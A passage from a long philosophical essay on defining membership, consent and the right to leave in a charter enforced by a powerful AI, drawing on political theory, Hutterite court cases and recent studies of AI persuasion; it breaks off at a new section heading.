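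If the enforcer kept the membership lists, it would need a test of who belongs. The appeals court's test was cultural and emotional, and an enforcer that applied it would be deciding what Santa Claran culture is. American courts can revise such judgements, and Congress could have opened the federal courts to people like Audrey Martinez at any time. Communities might have no similar way to correct an enforcer's judgements.

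Splitting the roles avoids some of this. The enforcer could use one definition for all communities to decide whom to protect and who is free to leave, while each community decided who votes and holds office. The enforcer would then have protected Audrey Martinez from violence, but she would still have had no vote, and her claim to her mother's house would have depended on how the charter treated shares. Some communities would still object, because they would have to protect people they had never accepted.

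### Who votes on who may vote

Letting the people concerned vote on these definitions may not be fairer, because the result can depend entirely on who is allowed to vote. Suppose the growers have doubled twice, so there are three million copies and three million original members across the three communities. The communities vote on whether copies count as members, with the growers in favour and everyone else against. The growers win by four million to two million if copies may vote, but lose by two million to one million if only the original members may. In both cases, the voters approve the same rule that determined who could vote.

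Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Holding an earlier vote to choose the electorate does not help, because that vote needs an electorate too. According to Arrhenius's *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, the theorist Frederick Whelan concluded that democratic theory could not itself settle such disputes. Arrhenius distinguishes the boundary problem from two related ones that a charter would also face: how much knowledge and rationality a voter needs, and whether proxies should represent those who can't take part, such as future generations. The growers' future copies would need such proxies on the founding day.

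Robert Goodin, another political theorist, found a disturbing consequence of Whelan's conclusion. If democratic theory doesn't determine who belongs, then no way of choosing the voters violates it, even one that excludes everyone who would have voted the other way. The principle he prefers gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision may affect, which in practice might mean nearly everyone in the world.

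Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, identifies three main answers. The right voters may be all those whom a decision affects, all those subject to it, or all those who share a national, social or cultural affinity. These lead to different results when the growers want to put up the structures that shade the commune, if each community has a third of the votes:

- If the affected vote, the growers and the commune tie, unless the objectors can show that the structures affect them too.
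- If everyone subject to the enforcer votes, all three communities take part and the objectors decide the matter.
- If affinity decides, the growers vote alone on what they build and approve it.

If each mind has one vote, the growers win in every case after ten doublings. So the decision to count copies can matter more than the choice between these principles, which democratic theorists have given much more attention.

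Some theorists avoid the problem by letting any group govern itself as long as it does not injure outsiders, which is close to the idea behind a meta-utopia. This makes the choice of voters less important, but only once someone has defined injury and decided which outsiders count. Settling those questions by vote would be circular in the same way. The builders would have to choose the first electorate by some other means. If they included copies, they would also have to decide how much weight to give the vote of a copy that the growers had designed to agree with them.

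## What counts as consent

A copy designed to agree with its makers can sign contracts as well as vote, so the enforcer has to decide whether its signature counts as consent. The enforcer would need a rule about consent even without such copies, because otherwise it would forbid many things that people want.

In the online dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple gives the example of a cancer patient who lets a surgeon cut out a tumour. An AI that protects bodies but has no concept of consent would see the operation as a stabbing and might stop the surgeon. Since a rule about boundaries would probably not cover cancer, the same AI would let the tumour kill the patient. Dalrymple hoped that "boundary protocols", an idea he credits to the researcher Andrew Critch, could deal with such cases, but he did not yet see how to work out the mathematics. A commenter raised harder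 cases, asking whether euthanasia always violates a bodily boundary if that boundary exists to keep someone alive, and how much alcohol one person may feed another.

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defines valid consent as an act by which people waive a right they hold. This fits the surgeon's case well, but it also means that consent is needed only where someone has a right. If the charter gives the commune no right to its starlight, the growers can block the light without asking.

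### The parts of a rule

Suppose the commune has that right, and the growers offer to pay for permission to shade its collectors. Before the enforcer can tell whether the commune has agreed, the charter must specify who can consent, what act expresses consent, what the person giving it must know, what cancels it and whether anyone can withdraw it.

Saint Vincent College, in Pennsylvania, covers several of these points in a short rule on sexual consent for its students. Consent has to be active, so silence doesn't count. People who are asleep, or too drunk to understand what is going on, cannot give it. Pressure and emotional manipulation rule it out. The rule makes sense for sexual consent, but a charter that applied it to trade would cancel most bargains, because bargaining nearly always involves some pressure. The builders would have to fall back on their definition of a threat and deal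 with the problems over baselines that it brings.

The ability to consent is harder to judge for copies than for students. Many laws use age as a rough test. If a copy's age were counted from its creation, one made this morning from a 50-year-old grower couldn't consent to anything for 18 years, even though it remembers decades of signing contracts. If the test were understanding instead, the growers could create a copy and get its signature a second later. Testing understanding seems fairer, as long as the decision doesn't also have to be judged reasonable. Otherwise, an enforcer might decide that no reasonable person would give up all private property, and nobody could join the commune.

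Philosophers disagree about whether silence can count as consent. In *Unintentional Consent*, Edward discusses an example from A. John Simmons in which a chairman moves next week's board meeting to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none. Simmons thought the members had consented, because they had time to object and an easy way to do it, but he also thought it absurd that anyone could consent without meaning to. Edward imagines a member who was daydreaming and missed the announcement. It would be normal to tell this person afterwards that they had agreed, so Edward suggests that to consent, people need only be responsible for the sign they gave. He allows for an exception, since silence might commit someone to a meeting but not to obeying a government.

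A charter that treated silence as consent would favour whoever can produce proposals faster than others can read them. The growers could publish ten thousand proposals a day, each with a week for objections, and the commune would be counted as agreeing to any it missed. If the charter required explicit agreement instead, a community that wanted nothing to change could block every proposal by not replying.

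Requiring consent to be informed creates a similar tension. The growers know much more than the commune about what their structures will do, so a strict requirement protects the commune. But it also lets the commune escape any bargain it regrets by showing that it hadn't understood some detail. Even people who understand every word of an agreement can disagree later about how much they permitted. Bagchi (2026) argues in *Consent and Disagreement* that many contract disputes are really disagreements about the scope of consent. For example, the commune and the growers might disagree about whether consent to the structures also covered taller replacements.

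A patient can withdraw consent before the anaesthetic but can hardly do so halfway through the operation. The growers would pay very little for permission that the commune could withdraw whenever it liked, but permission it could never withdraw would bind people born later to a bargain they had no part in.

### Locke's traveller and Hume's sleeping passenger

In his *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke thought that only consent, express or tacit, could place a free person under a government. He held that people who expressly promise to join a political society become full members for good, unless the government collapses or expels them. Owning land in a country, lodging there for a week or just travelling along its roads counts as tacit consent. It obliges people to obey the country's laws for as long as they do these things, but doesn't make them members.

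Locke also held that parents cannot bind their children by any agreement but can attach conditions to the land they leave them. Under these rules, the commune's founders could not promise that their grandchildren would accept the shade. They could, however, sell the land's right to light before leaving them the land, which would put the grandchildren in much the same position.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that tacit consent was mostly a fiction. In *Of the Original Contract*, he asked whether a poor artisan who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has a free choice to leave the country. He compared the artisan to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would drown if he left it. Nobody would say that this man freely consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard. Hume also argued that people can consent only to what they think depends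 on their choice, and most believe they owe obedience from birth. He thought the best case of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its laws. He still called consent "the best and most sacred" foundation of government, but thought that hardly any government had ever had it.

Everyone would be in the sleeping passenger's position towards the enforcer. People who disliked their community might be able to move to another, but the same enforcer would govern them there. Locke's discontented subjects could look for land that nobody owned, but the charter covers that too. So if living under the enforcer's protection counted as agreeing to the charter, everyone born under it would count as agreeing from birth, and so would people who had opposed it since the founding day. This would favour the builders, because any charter they wrote would count as accepted by everyone.

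Modern readers disagree about how much consent Locke's theory requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke’s Political Philosophy*, Simmons argues that staying in a country is not a free choice if the only alternative is to give up all one's property and emigrate. He concludes that Locke's arguments tend to support the view that most people have no duty to obey their government. John Dunn thinks Locke required only that people be "not unwilling". Hannah Pitkin thinks Locke cared mainly about the quality of the government, so on her reading, walking the streets under a tyrant is not consent to tyranny.

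Pitkin's reading is close to hypothetical consent, which asks what people would agree to instead of what they did agree to. Doctors reason this way about unconscious patients. Neyman's suggestion that the enforcer could simulate the agreement of a panel would apply the same reasoning to whole communities. It would cover newborns and future people, and nobody could hold out for better terms. But the answer depends on how the question describes the people whose consent is simulated. The objectors would never accept the growers' contests as they are now, but they might not mind them if they had full information and no religious beliefs. A superintelligence could perhaps predict both answers perfectly, but someone would still have to choose which question to ask.

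Express consent needs no such choice, but it lets anyone who refuses block the arrangement. If the charter itself required everyone's express consent, a single objector could prevent it from taking effect.

### Who may waive a protection

Hume was also sceptical about agreements that a few people make for many. When the English changed their king in the Revolution of 1688, he wrote, a majority among seven hundred people decided the matter for nearly ten million. He also wrote that people were handed over like a dowry when their country passed to a foreign ruler through a marriage or a will.

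The same issue arises on a smaller scale in the earlier example, where the structures were worth 70 to the growers and cost the commune 50 in lost light. Suppose a council of ten runs the commune. If the council can consent for everybody, the growers could pay each councillor 1, for a total of 10, instead of paying the commune at least 50. Even if the charter bans bribes, the council might sell the light honestly and spend the money on a monument that only the councillors want. Letting leaders consent for everybody therefore favours the leaders and any neighbour who finds it cheaper to satisfy ten people than a million.

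Requiring every member's consent has the opposite result. Even if each member independently had a 99.999 per cent chance of saying yes, the chance that all one million would do so is

0.99999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. Any member who noticed this could also demand most of the gain from the deal in return for a signature. A grower who owns a collector can sell its light without asking anyone. The rule applies equally to both communities, but it makes trade nearly impossible for the one that owns things in common.

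Majority voting would let the commune trade, but 500,001 members could then waive the other 499,999 members' protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related dispute about tax. Locke allowed a majority to consent to taxes for everyone, while Nozick read him as letting a majority tax only as much as the government needs to protect property.

Perhaps the charter could let individuals decide about their own bodies and communities decide about their common property. That would allow both the operation and a modest sale of light. But people need light to live, so a council that sold nearly all of it would also be deciding about their bodies. The enforcer would need a rule setting a minimum amount of light that no council could sell.

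There may also be protections that nobody should be able to waive. Edward gives the example of a child who consents to hard labour. The consent creates no obligation because the child needs protecting. If consent to being killed did not count under the charter, the growers' contests would have to stop, even with willing fighters, which the objectors would not achieve under most definitions of harm. But the same clause would end euthanasia in communities that allow it. Any list of such protections turns somebody's moral views into law for everyone, which may be right for slavery but is much harder to justify for boxing.

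### Wants that fit the circumstances

So far the members have known what they wanted. In an old fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, a social theorist, used it in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to argue against judging a society only by how well it satisfies people's wants. The fox would say he loses nothing if others keep the grapes from him, but his opinion can hardly justify doing so, because he formed it only after expecting to go without. Elster called wants of this kind adaptive preferences.

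In *Women and Human Development*, the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes real cases from India. Vasanti stayed in an abusive marriage for years because she saw abuse as painful but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma did heavier work than the men at a brick kiln for less pay, and did not think anyone had wronged her. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met women who had been severely malnourished but had not thought of themselves that way. They began to demand clean water and electricity only after a government programme encouraged them to question their conditions. An enforcer that waited for complaints would not have helped any of these women.

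Critics of such programmes ask what right outsiders have to tell women what is good for them. Nussbaum takes this worry seriously. She rejects both the view that all existing wants count equally and the view that wants don't matter. She starts from a list of things people should be able to do, and gives their wants a smaller role in supporting it. It matters to her, for example, that the women in Andhra Pradesh were glad of the changes and would not have chosen to go back.

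Ramsahoye raises the more extreme possibility that a community with advanced AI could manufacture members who share its values from the start, so it would never need to stop them from leaving. Suppose such a community designs fighters who want above all to fight to the death, and every one of them signs a consent form.

There is a strong case that these signatures are worthless. The fox at least adjusted his own wants, whereas the growers adjusted the fighters' wants to suit terms they had already chosen. In effect, the growers consented on the fighters' behalf. The signatures also tell the enforcer nothing. Agreement is normally evidence that terms are good for someone, because they might have refused. One can measure its strength by the ratio

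P(agrees if the terms are good for them) / P(agrees if the terms are bad for them)

If ordinary people accept nine in ten good offers and one in ten bad ones, they are nine times as likely to sign good terms as bad ones, so a signature turns even odds that the terms are good into odds of 9 to 1. The fighters would sign either way, so their signatures leave the odds unchanged. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that if AI systems come to matter morally, designing them to be willing servants would violate their autonomy, even though they would want to serve. He treats this as a reason against creating them that other reasons could outweigh.

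One reply is that all upbringing shapes what people want. The commune raises its children to feel comfortable without belongings, and the objectors raise theirs to be horrified by the contests. None of these children chose their values, so if consent doesn't count when upbringing has shaped what a person wants, nobody's consent counts. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen defends even designing robots that want to serve people, against a consensus that this would be a new form of slavery. The argument from evidence doesn't clearly distinguish design from upbringing either. If 99.9 per cent of the commune's children accept its rules when the rules are good for them, and 99 per cent accept them when they are bad, the ratio is only about 1.01, so their acceptance is very weak evidence that the rules are good for them.

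This reply is better at showing that the difference is a matter of degree than at showing that there is no difference. The builders would still have to draw a line somewhere. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, proposes one based on covert influence. He thinks adaptive preferences undermine autonomy because the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the want. Someone who deliberately learns to like what is available does not lose autonomy in this way. The table compares this line with three others.

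| Consent does not count if | Whom the line favours | How a community could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone designed the person's wants before birth | The commune and the objectors, who shape their children afterwards | Create blank copies and train them for a week |
| The influence was covert, as Colburn proposes | Communities that shape their members openly | Tell the fighters exactly how the growers designed them |
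| Almost nobody with that upbringing ever refuses | Communities that are bad at passing on their values | Design one fighter in a hundred to refuse |
| The person lacks something on a list like Nussbaum's | Communities whose way of life already fits the list | Offer the missing things to people who will never want them |

The last line may be the hardest to evade, because it depends on how people live and not on how they came to want that life. It doesn't force a comfortable life on anyone, since Nussbaum asks only that people be able to have the things on her list. A monk who fasts when he could eat passes the test. But a fighter who is free to leave the arena and never will might pass it too. Nussbaum could answer that her list includes the ability to think critically about one's own life, which a fighter designed never to question fighting would lack. The enforcer would then have to judge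 how much questioning is enough, and some devout communities would have reason to fear being judged to fall short.

### Influence in the open

A ban on covert influence would probably attract the most support, since few communities would openly ask for the right to manipulate their members in secret. Ramsahoye warns of AI that steers a population's values so gradually that people experience the change as voluntary. Some evidence now exists on how well a mild version of this works.

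In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For one group, the chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view. That conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

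Part of the gap arose because 40 per cent of the covert group never encountered the message. Among those who encountered an argument for the assigned side, the estimated effect was still only 0.068. The comparison is limited because the researchers measured the open effect straight after the conversation and deliberately made the covert arguments mild. Even so, open influence may be the stronger kind, and a rule that bans only covert influence would miss it.

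Requiring people to be well informed might not help either. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than championship debaters and professional canvassers, largely because it could supply more information faster. A community could therefore meet a strict information requirement and persuade its members in the same conversation.

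Velez and colleagues are somewhat reassured that chatbots cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the wider world. But a community might be able to make its members listen, for instance at a compulsory weekly assembly. Banning only covert influence would therefore favour leaders who can compel people to listen.

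Banning open persuasion as well would go too far. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The objectors need persuasion to end the contests peacefully. A narrower rule could let anyone leave a persuasive conversation, and could void consent that people give within a month of one they had to attend.

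The charter could also slow the AI down. Hackenburg and colleagues found that human experts, after coaching, could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. That limit would suit the commune and the objectors, but it would make conversation almost impossible for growers who think thousands of times faster than humans.

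## What a right to leave includes

Proposals for a meta-utopia rely much more on the right to leave a community than on the right to leave a persuasive conversation, which protects people for an hour or two. If anyone who dislikes the terms can leave, the enforcer may not have to judge whether the commune's rules are fair or whether a copy really consented to its contract.

A charter can protect leaving in two ways. It can forbid communities from stopping anyone who wants to go, or it can guarantee effective exit, meaning that members can leave in practice. A commune member who has no money, no friends outside and no idea where else she could live is free to go if nobody stops her, but she doesn't have effective exit.

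### The case for a bare right

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas is the best-known defender of the view that a right to leave means only that no one may stop members from leaving. As Fagan (2006) explains in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, Kukathas argues that some cultures do not value personal independence, so a state that promotes it imposes one culture's ideal on the rest. He wants the state to tolerate communities without judging them. Individuals have the right to leave, which he calls their "only fundamental right", and any other rights either follow from it or come from the community. They don't have to prove mistreatment, because wanting to leave is enough. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, adds that freedom of association is valuable even to people with no interest in freedom, since it lets them live by their beliefs with others who share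 them.

An enforcer could apply this right fairly easily. It would have to check whether anyone was holding a member back by force or threats, but not whether the community was a good place to live. The right also suits the commune, which could keep strict rules and owe nothing to people who rejected them.

Fagan compares Kukathas with two other theorists of cultural diversity, Bhikhu Parekh and Will Kymlicka. All three think that a right to leave is necessary to protect people from oppressive communities, but only Kukathas thinks it is sufficient. Fagan objects that having the right is different from being able to use it. To leave, people have to think and act against the culture that formed them, and some cultures make this much harder for women than for men.

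In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. A community that treats women badly may also give girls little schooling, marry them off young and teach them that a woman's place is to obey. By the time a woman has reason to go, she may have children, no income and little confidence that she could manage alone. Okin thought that the right to leave should override any right of the group, but that the right alone gives the least protection where oppression is worst.

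The ability to leave also matters to people who stay. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members who can leave may get more attention when they complain. The earlier bargaining formula gives a rough idea of how much a member who stays could gain. Suppose a community must pay 10 units to anyone who leaves. A member's fallback rises by 10 and the community's falls by 10, so she can expect 10 more units if she stays.

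### Which costs a community may impose

Leaving a community always involves some loss. Ben-Porath (2010), in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, cites the theorist Jacob Levy's remark that a culture people can leave without losing anything isn't really a culture. So a charter has to specify which losses are acceptable.

In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the political philosopher Brian Barry divided the losses people suffer when they leave a group into three kinds. Suppose an objector comes to think that copying minds is fine, and leaves. She can no longer take part in the objectors' worship. Barry called such losses intrinsic, because they are part of what leaving means and no state could prevent them. Her old friends also stop inviting her to dinner. This loss is associative. It arises because people are free to choose their company, and a liberal state should not prevent it. Her employer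 also dismisses her for leaving the faith. Barry called such losses external, and thought that the state may forbid groups to impose them.

The division works fairly well for a church whose members have jobs and houses elsewhere. It is harder to apply to the commune, where the community is also the employer and the landlord. The commune could say that losing the use of common property is an intrinsic cost, since membership means sharing it. A woman who has worked there for 30 years could reply that the commune is keeping her savings, which is an external cost. Barry's categories don't settle this until someone decides whether part of the common store is hers.

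### Hofer v. Hofer

The Supreme Court of Canada decided a case of this kind in 1970. Hutterites are Christians who live in farming colonies and hold all property in common. The Interlake Colony in Manitoba expelled some members who had left the Hutterite faith for the Radio Church of God, and the expelled members asked for a share of the colony's assets.

The court upheld the expulsions and refused the claim. The Federal Court of Appeal's *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975) quotes Justice Ritchie's majority reasons. He accepted that the colony was a prosperous farming community but called it "merely an arm of the church" and could not see it as any kind of partnership. No member had a right to the colony's profits, so the expelled members had no share to take with them.

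Justice Pigeon dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to give up a religion, and that a church may not make rules that deny its members this freedom. In his view, the colony's rules made it almost impossible for people who had spent their lives there to change their faith.

The majority's ruling protects a group's freedom to live by its belief in common ownership, while Pigeon's approach protects the member who stops believing. This conflict is explicit in the later articles of another Manitoba colony, reproduced in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Lakeside Colony of Hutterian Brethren v. Hofer* (1992). The members acknowledge that all Canadians have freedom of religion, then promise to leave, with no claim to any property, if they change their religion.

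The Lakeside case began with a quarrel over the patent on a hog feeder. The colony expelled Daniel Hofer Sr. and his supporters, and the court voided the expulsions because the colony had not given them proper notice. Esau's *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes* reports that the colony then gave notice and expelled them again. A Manitoba court upheld the new expulsions and ruled that the former members had no claim to the assets, although they had lived there all their lives. An enforcer that followed these cases would guarantee leavers a fair hearing but no money.

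The same definition helped Hutterites who stayed. In *Wipf*, the tax authorities had treated each member as earning an equal share of the colony's profits. The court applied *Hofer v. Hofer* and held that members were entitled only to their keep, so they owed tax only on its value.

### A colony of 100 people

Suppose one of the commune's many colonies has 100 members and assets of 10 million. Of this, 2 million is liquid, meaning cash or things the colony can sell quickly, and the rest is land and buildings. An equal share is 100,000 per member. The table shows what happens under four possible rules if 20 members leave.

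| Rule | Each leaver receives | Cost to the colony | Assets per remaining member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers take nothing | 0 | 0 | 125,000 |
| An equal share at once | 100,000 | 2 million immediately | 100,000 |
| An equal share over ten years | 10,000 a year | 200,000 a year | 100,000 once the colony has paid |
| A fixed starting grant | 20,000 | 400,000 | 120,000 |

Under the top rule, leaving is ruinous for anyone who owns nothing else. Each member who stays gains 25,000, so the members have some reason to expel people.

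Paying each leaver an equal share at once makes leaving practical, but 20 departures use up all the liquid assets, and the next one forces the colony to sell land. If a hurried sale brings in only 80 per cent of the land's value, the colony must sell land worth 125,000 to pay each leaver 100,000. After 20 more departures, the remaining 60 members have about 91,700 each. Anyone who expects others to leave therefore does better by going early, as depositors do in a bank run. The colony could collapse even if most members like living there, because they fear being the last to leave.

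The charter may apply the same rule to everybody, such as "a leaver has no claim on common property" or "a leaver may take an equal share of common property". Neither rule affects the growers, because they own their property privately. A grower who leaves takes her own holdings, and the community doesn't have to sell anything. For the commune, the choice of rule determines whether members can afford to leave and whether its colonies survive when members leave.

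The rules lower in the table are gentler on both sides. With a grant of 20,000, the liquid assets could pay for all 100 members to leave. But people who had spent their working lives in the colony might think a fifth of a share is too little, and spreading a full share over ten years leaves them short of money when they most need it. The charter would also need a minimum period of membership, or people could join a colony for a month to collect the payment.

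The Dispatch's *Justice by Association* suggests another option, in which the state could subsidise people who leave insular religious groups that pool their resources, instead of weakening those groups' rights. This would spare both the colony and the leaver the cost. But if the enforcer raised the money with an equal tax on each person, and four million of the six million people were growers, the growers would pay two-thirds of a cost that arises only from common ownership.

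A rule that let leavers take whatever their minds need to keep running would reverse the positions. The commune would lose nothing, because its members carry their brains with them. But a grower who owns a computer that runs a thousand copies could lose the machine if they all left. Without such a rule, the copies might have no way to leave except by switching themselves off.

### When half the colony goes

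When a community splits, it can be unclear who is leaving, because each side may say that it is the true community and that the other has left. This happened to the Hutterites in the early 1990s, when one of their three branches, with about 100 colonies in Manitoba, divided almost evenly over its leader. Some colonies split internally, and rival groups fought for control of the assets.

Esau describes how courts have treated such disputes. Canadian courts look for the terms on which the church held its property. If the terms tie the property to membership, and membership is decided by majority vote, the majority can expel the minority and keep everything. If the terms tie the property to a doctrine, the people who still hold that doctrine may keep everything, however few they are. An Ontario judge suggested in 1867 that even one faithful member could prevail against the rest of a congregation.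 American courts refused to decide two of the Hutterite disputes because that would have meant ruling on religion.

Suppose 51 of the colony's 100 members come to accept private property. Under majority rule, the other 49 count as the leavers and get nothing, whereas under the founding doctrine the 51 do. If 99 people changed their minds, the doctrine would let the last believer keep all 10 million. The doctrinal rule favours people who resist change, while majority rule favours whoever can win a vote, which in the growers' communities could be whoever makes the most copies.

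The Hutterite leaders eventually agreed to divide the assets of the split colonies in proportion to how many members each side had. A group could then leave with its share, but a single Hutterite who left would still have received nothing. A charter could adopt the same rule, but it would have to specify how many people make a group. If the minimum were ten, nine unhappy members would have a strong reason to recruit one more.

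### Tickets, lessons and taxes

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, people get much more than permission to leave, including free tickets and compulsory lessons. UniGov keeps embassies in the communities, and anyone who asks at one can be living elsewhere the next day. If a community threatens the family of someone who wants to leave, or uses even slight coercion to keep her, UniGov burns the city. The lessons tell children, who may not know that they can leave, where to find a UniGov representative.

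These measures deal with distance and ignorance, and with force if the enforcer can recognise it. But the objectors might announce that nobody will ever again speak to a person who leaves. In Barry's terms this is an associative cost, which a community may impose, but it also looks like a threat to anyone thinking of leaving. If announced shunning counts as coercion, close-knit communities lose their main sanction, while loosely connected ones such as the growers give up very little.

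The compulsory lessons also affect communities unequally. They take only an hour a week from a community whose children already know about the alternatives, but they may lead the next generation to leave a community that depends on isolation. Ben-Porath thinks policies that prepare children to leave can threaten a community's way of life, and would rather help adults who have already decided to go.

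*Consenting Adults?* (Mazie, 2005) discusses the Amish custom of rumspringa, in which young people from the age of 16 have a year or more free of church rules before they choose whether to be baptised. They can try cars, alcohol and rock music. Mazie doubts that, even with this custom, the right to leave is a good test of whether a liberal state should accommodate a group. He thinks supporters of tolerance underestimate what a meaningful right to leave requires, while supporters of autonomy underestimate how much interference it would take to provide one.

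Alexander proposes a tax on people who leave a community after using its schools. He notices that this would awkwardly require a lesbian who fled a conservative Christian community to pay taxes to it, so he suggests that the money could go to UniGov instead. But then the old community gets nothing back for its schools, and UniGov earns money whenever somebody leaves.

The tax is also based only on what the leaver received. Suppose a woman's schooling cost her colony 50,000, and she then worked there for 30 years, producing 5,000 a year more than it cost to support her. She has contributed 150,000, so if both are counted, the colony owes her 100,000. A charter that taxed her for the schooling and ignored the work would favour the commune. If "education" included the memories that a copy starts with, the growers could charge every copy for the upbringing of the person it came from, and no copy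 could leave without a large debt.

### The capital at the top of the list

UniGov's teachers give children a list of communities that always starts with the capital. UniGov runs the capital itself, admits anyone who wants to live there, and considers it a neutral choice for people with no particular destination in mind. The list always ends with a reminder that people who gather enough support can get a ship and found their own community.

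Suppose the growers, the commune and the objectors have one million members each, and births replace the people who leave. Each year 10,000 members leave each community. A third of all leavers have no preference and go to the first place on the list, the capital, which gains 10,000 people a year. If the capital's own births and deaths balance, it has 1.5 million residents after 150 years, a third of the total, while each of the other communities has 22 per cent. If the charter used the earlier one-third test, the capital would be the only major power and could rewrite the charter alone.

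UniGov, which would run the capital, would gain from this arrangement even if it taught honestly. It would decide what children learn about every community, receive the leavers who had not decided where to go, and perhaps collect the tax on them. It would also write the child-rearing laws, and stricter laws might make life in some communities less attractive. UniGov might use none of these powers for its own benefit. But its income and population would grow whenever people left the other communities, so those communities would have reason to distrust its lessons.

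The capital also needs rules of its own. If its residents rent flats and work for wages, a grower will feel at home there sooner than someone from the commune who has never handled money. Permitting fights to the death would offend the objectors, and banning them would offend some growers. Listing the communities in random order would remove one advantage. Abolishing the capital would be riskier, because it is the only place in Alexander's story that has to let everyone in.

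### What it shows when people stay

Nozick expected people to leave communities that served them badly, so a community that kept its members would presumably be doing something right. Bader's *The framework for utopia* examines the model behind this idea. Nozick imagined people who can create new worlds just by thinking of them. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable world they would rather live in. Since people can move between these imaginary worlds with almost no difficulty, those who stay in one must think it the best available.

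Bader points out that the inference fails when moving is costly. People may prefer another community and stay because getting there would cost too much. In symbols, a person stays if

*V*(there) − *V*(here) < *C*

where *V* is how much she values life in each place and *C* is the cost of moving. Suppose a colony member rates her present life at 50 and life among the growers at 80. If moving costs 40, she stays, although she would much rather live elsewhere. Her staying shows only that the difference is less than 40.

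A community can therefore keep its members by raising *C* instead of making their lives better. If the enforcer judged communities by how many people left, a colony that sent leavers away with nothing could look happier than one that paid them 100,000. A large enough payment makes *C* negative, so people may leave even the community they like best.

Bader adds that moving costs can keep people in an arrangement worse than another they could have had. For example, 40 members of the colony might all prefer to found a new one together, though none would go alone. Alexander's free ship is meant for such groups, but someone has to gather support first, and asking neighbours to leave may be dangerous in a community that shuns disloyal members. An enforcer could reduce the danger by keeping a secret register and telling people only when enough of them had signed.

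Requiring that people stay voluntarily does not help enough either. For Bader, staying is voluntary only if nobody coerces people to stay and moving costs play no part. Real communities can meet the first condition, but moving always has costs, so the enforcer would have to estimate what people would do if it had none. Even an accurate estimate would matter little for members raised to want only their present life.

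### Somewhere to go

Even a person who can afford to leave needs a place that will accept her. Kukathas (2013), in *Exit, freedom and gender*, recognises that the right to leave depends partly on the society a person wants to enter. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country and to return to their own, but no general right to settle in another.

In the Archipelago, communities other than the capital may restrict immigration. Suppose there is no capital. The growers admit only people who agree to be copied, the objectors refuse anyone who has watched a contest, and the commune refuses anyone who won't give up private property. Each rule is an ordinary use of freedom of association. A grower who has watched one contest, hates copying and wants to keep her savings may leave at any time, but no other community will admit her.

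Groups can also produce this result on purpose. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes a hypothetical private association that maintains racial segregation by refusing to deal with people, including any white person who won't take part. Each member does only what an individual is free to do, yet together they can leave some people with no way out, and an enforcer that looked only for force would have no grounds to intervene.

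Ben-Porath proposes combining a fairly narrow right to leave with what she calls entrance paths, which help people who have left to find work, make friends and take part in public life. She compares them with the help that documented immigrants receive. One of her examples is the "lost boys" of the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous sect in the United States. Some left by choice, and the leader sent others away because polygamy required fewer young men than young women. Many then struggled with unemployment and drug or alcohol abuse, and their example may have discouraged other boys from leaving.

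Her proposal assumes a larger society outside the group that people can enter. In a meta-utopia there may be only other communities, so the charter might have to make some of them admit people. An unlimited duty to admit people would favour the growers. They could send 1,000,001 copies to join the commune's one million members, win the next vote and abolish common ownership. Admitting even a few people would burden the commune more, because they would share its common store, whereas the growers could admit people without giving them anything.

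A yearly limit would slow this down but not prevent it. If each community had to accept newcomers equal to 1 per cent of its membership each year, newcomers alone could double the commune's size in about 70 years. The charter could let communities refuse people who reject their basic rules, but then the grower who hates copying would be stranded again.

Perhaps leavers could instead take enough resources with them to live without joining anyone. Yudkowsky's minimum share for new citizens could do this if it belonged to the person and not to the community. With the earlier figures, the commune has 100 units per million members and the minimum is 60, so each leaver would take three-fifths of an average share. A growers' community that had copied its members until each had only the minimum would have to hand over a leaver's whole share. Taking a share would help most with light or computing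 power, which are easy to divide. People who cannot live alone would still need someone to take them in, and for a small child or a patient who needs constant care, that may matter more than any share of the region.

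## Can any definition be neutral?

A rule that lets people take a share of resources when they leave does more for those who can live alone than for a small child. Every other definition of exit also suited some people better than others, and so did the definitions of harm, aggression, membership and consent. One could turn this pattern into a general argument:

1. Before an enforcer can apply a key word of the charter, someone must supply a baseline, a threshold or a class of protected parties.
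2. The ordinary meaning of the word leaves several versions open.
3. Different versions have different winners.
4. So whichever version the builders choose, they favour someone.

The examples make this conclusion tempting, but they can't establish a claim about every possible definition.

### Choices that hardly matter

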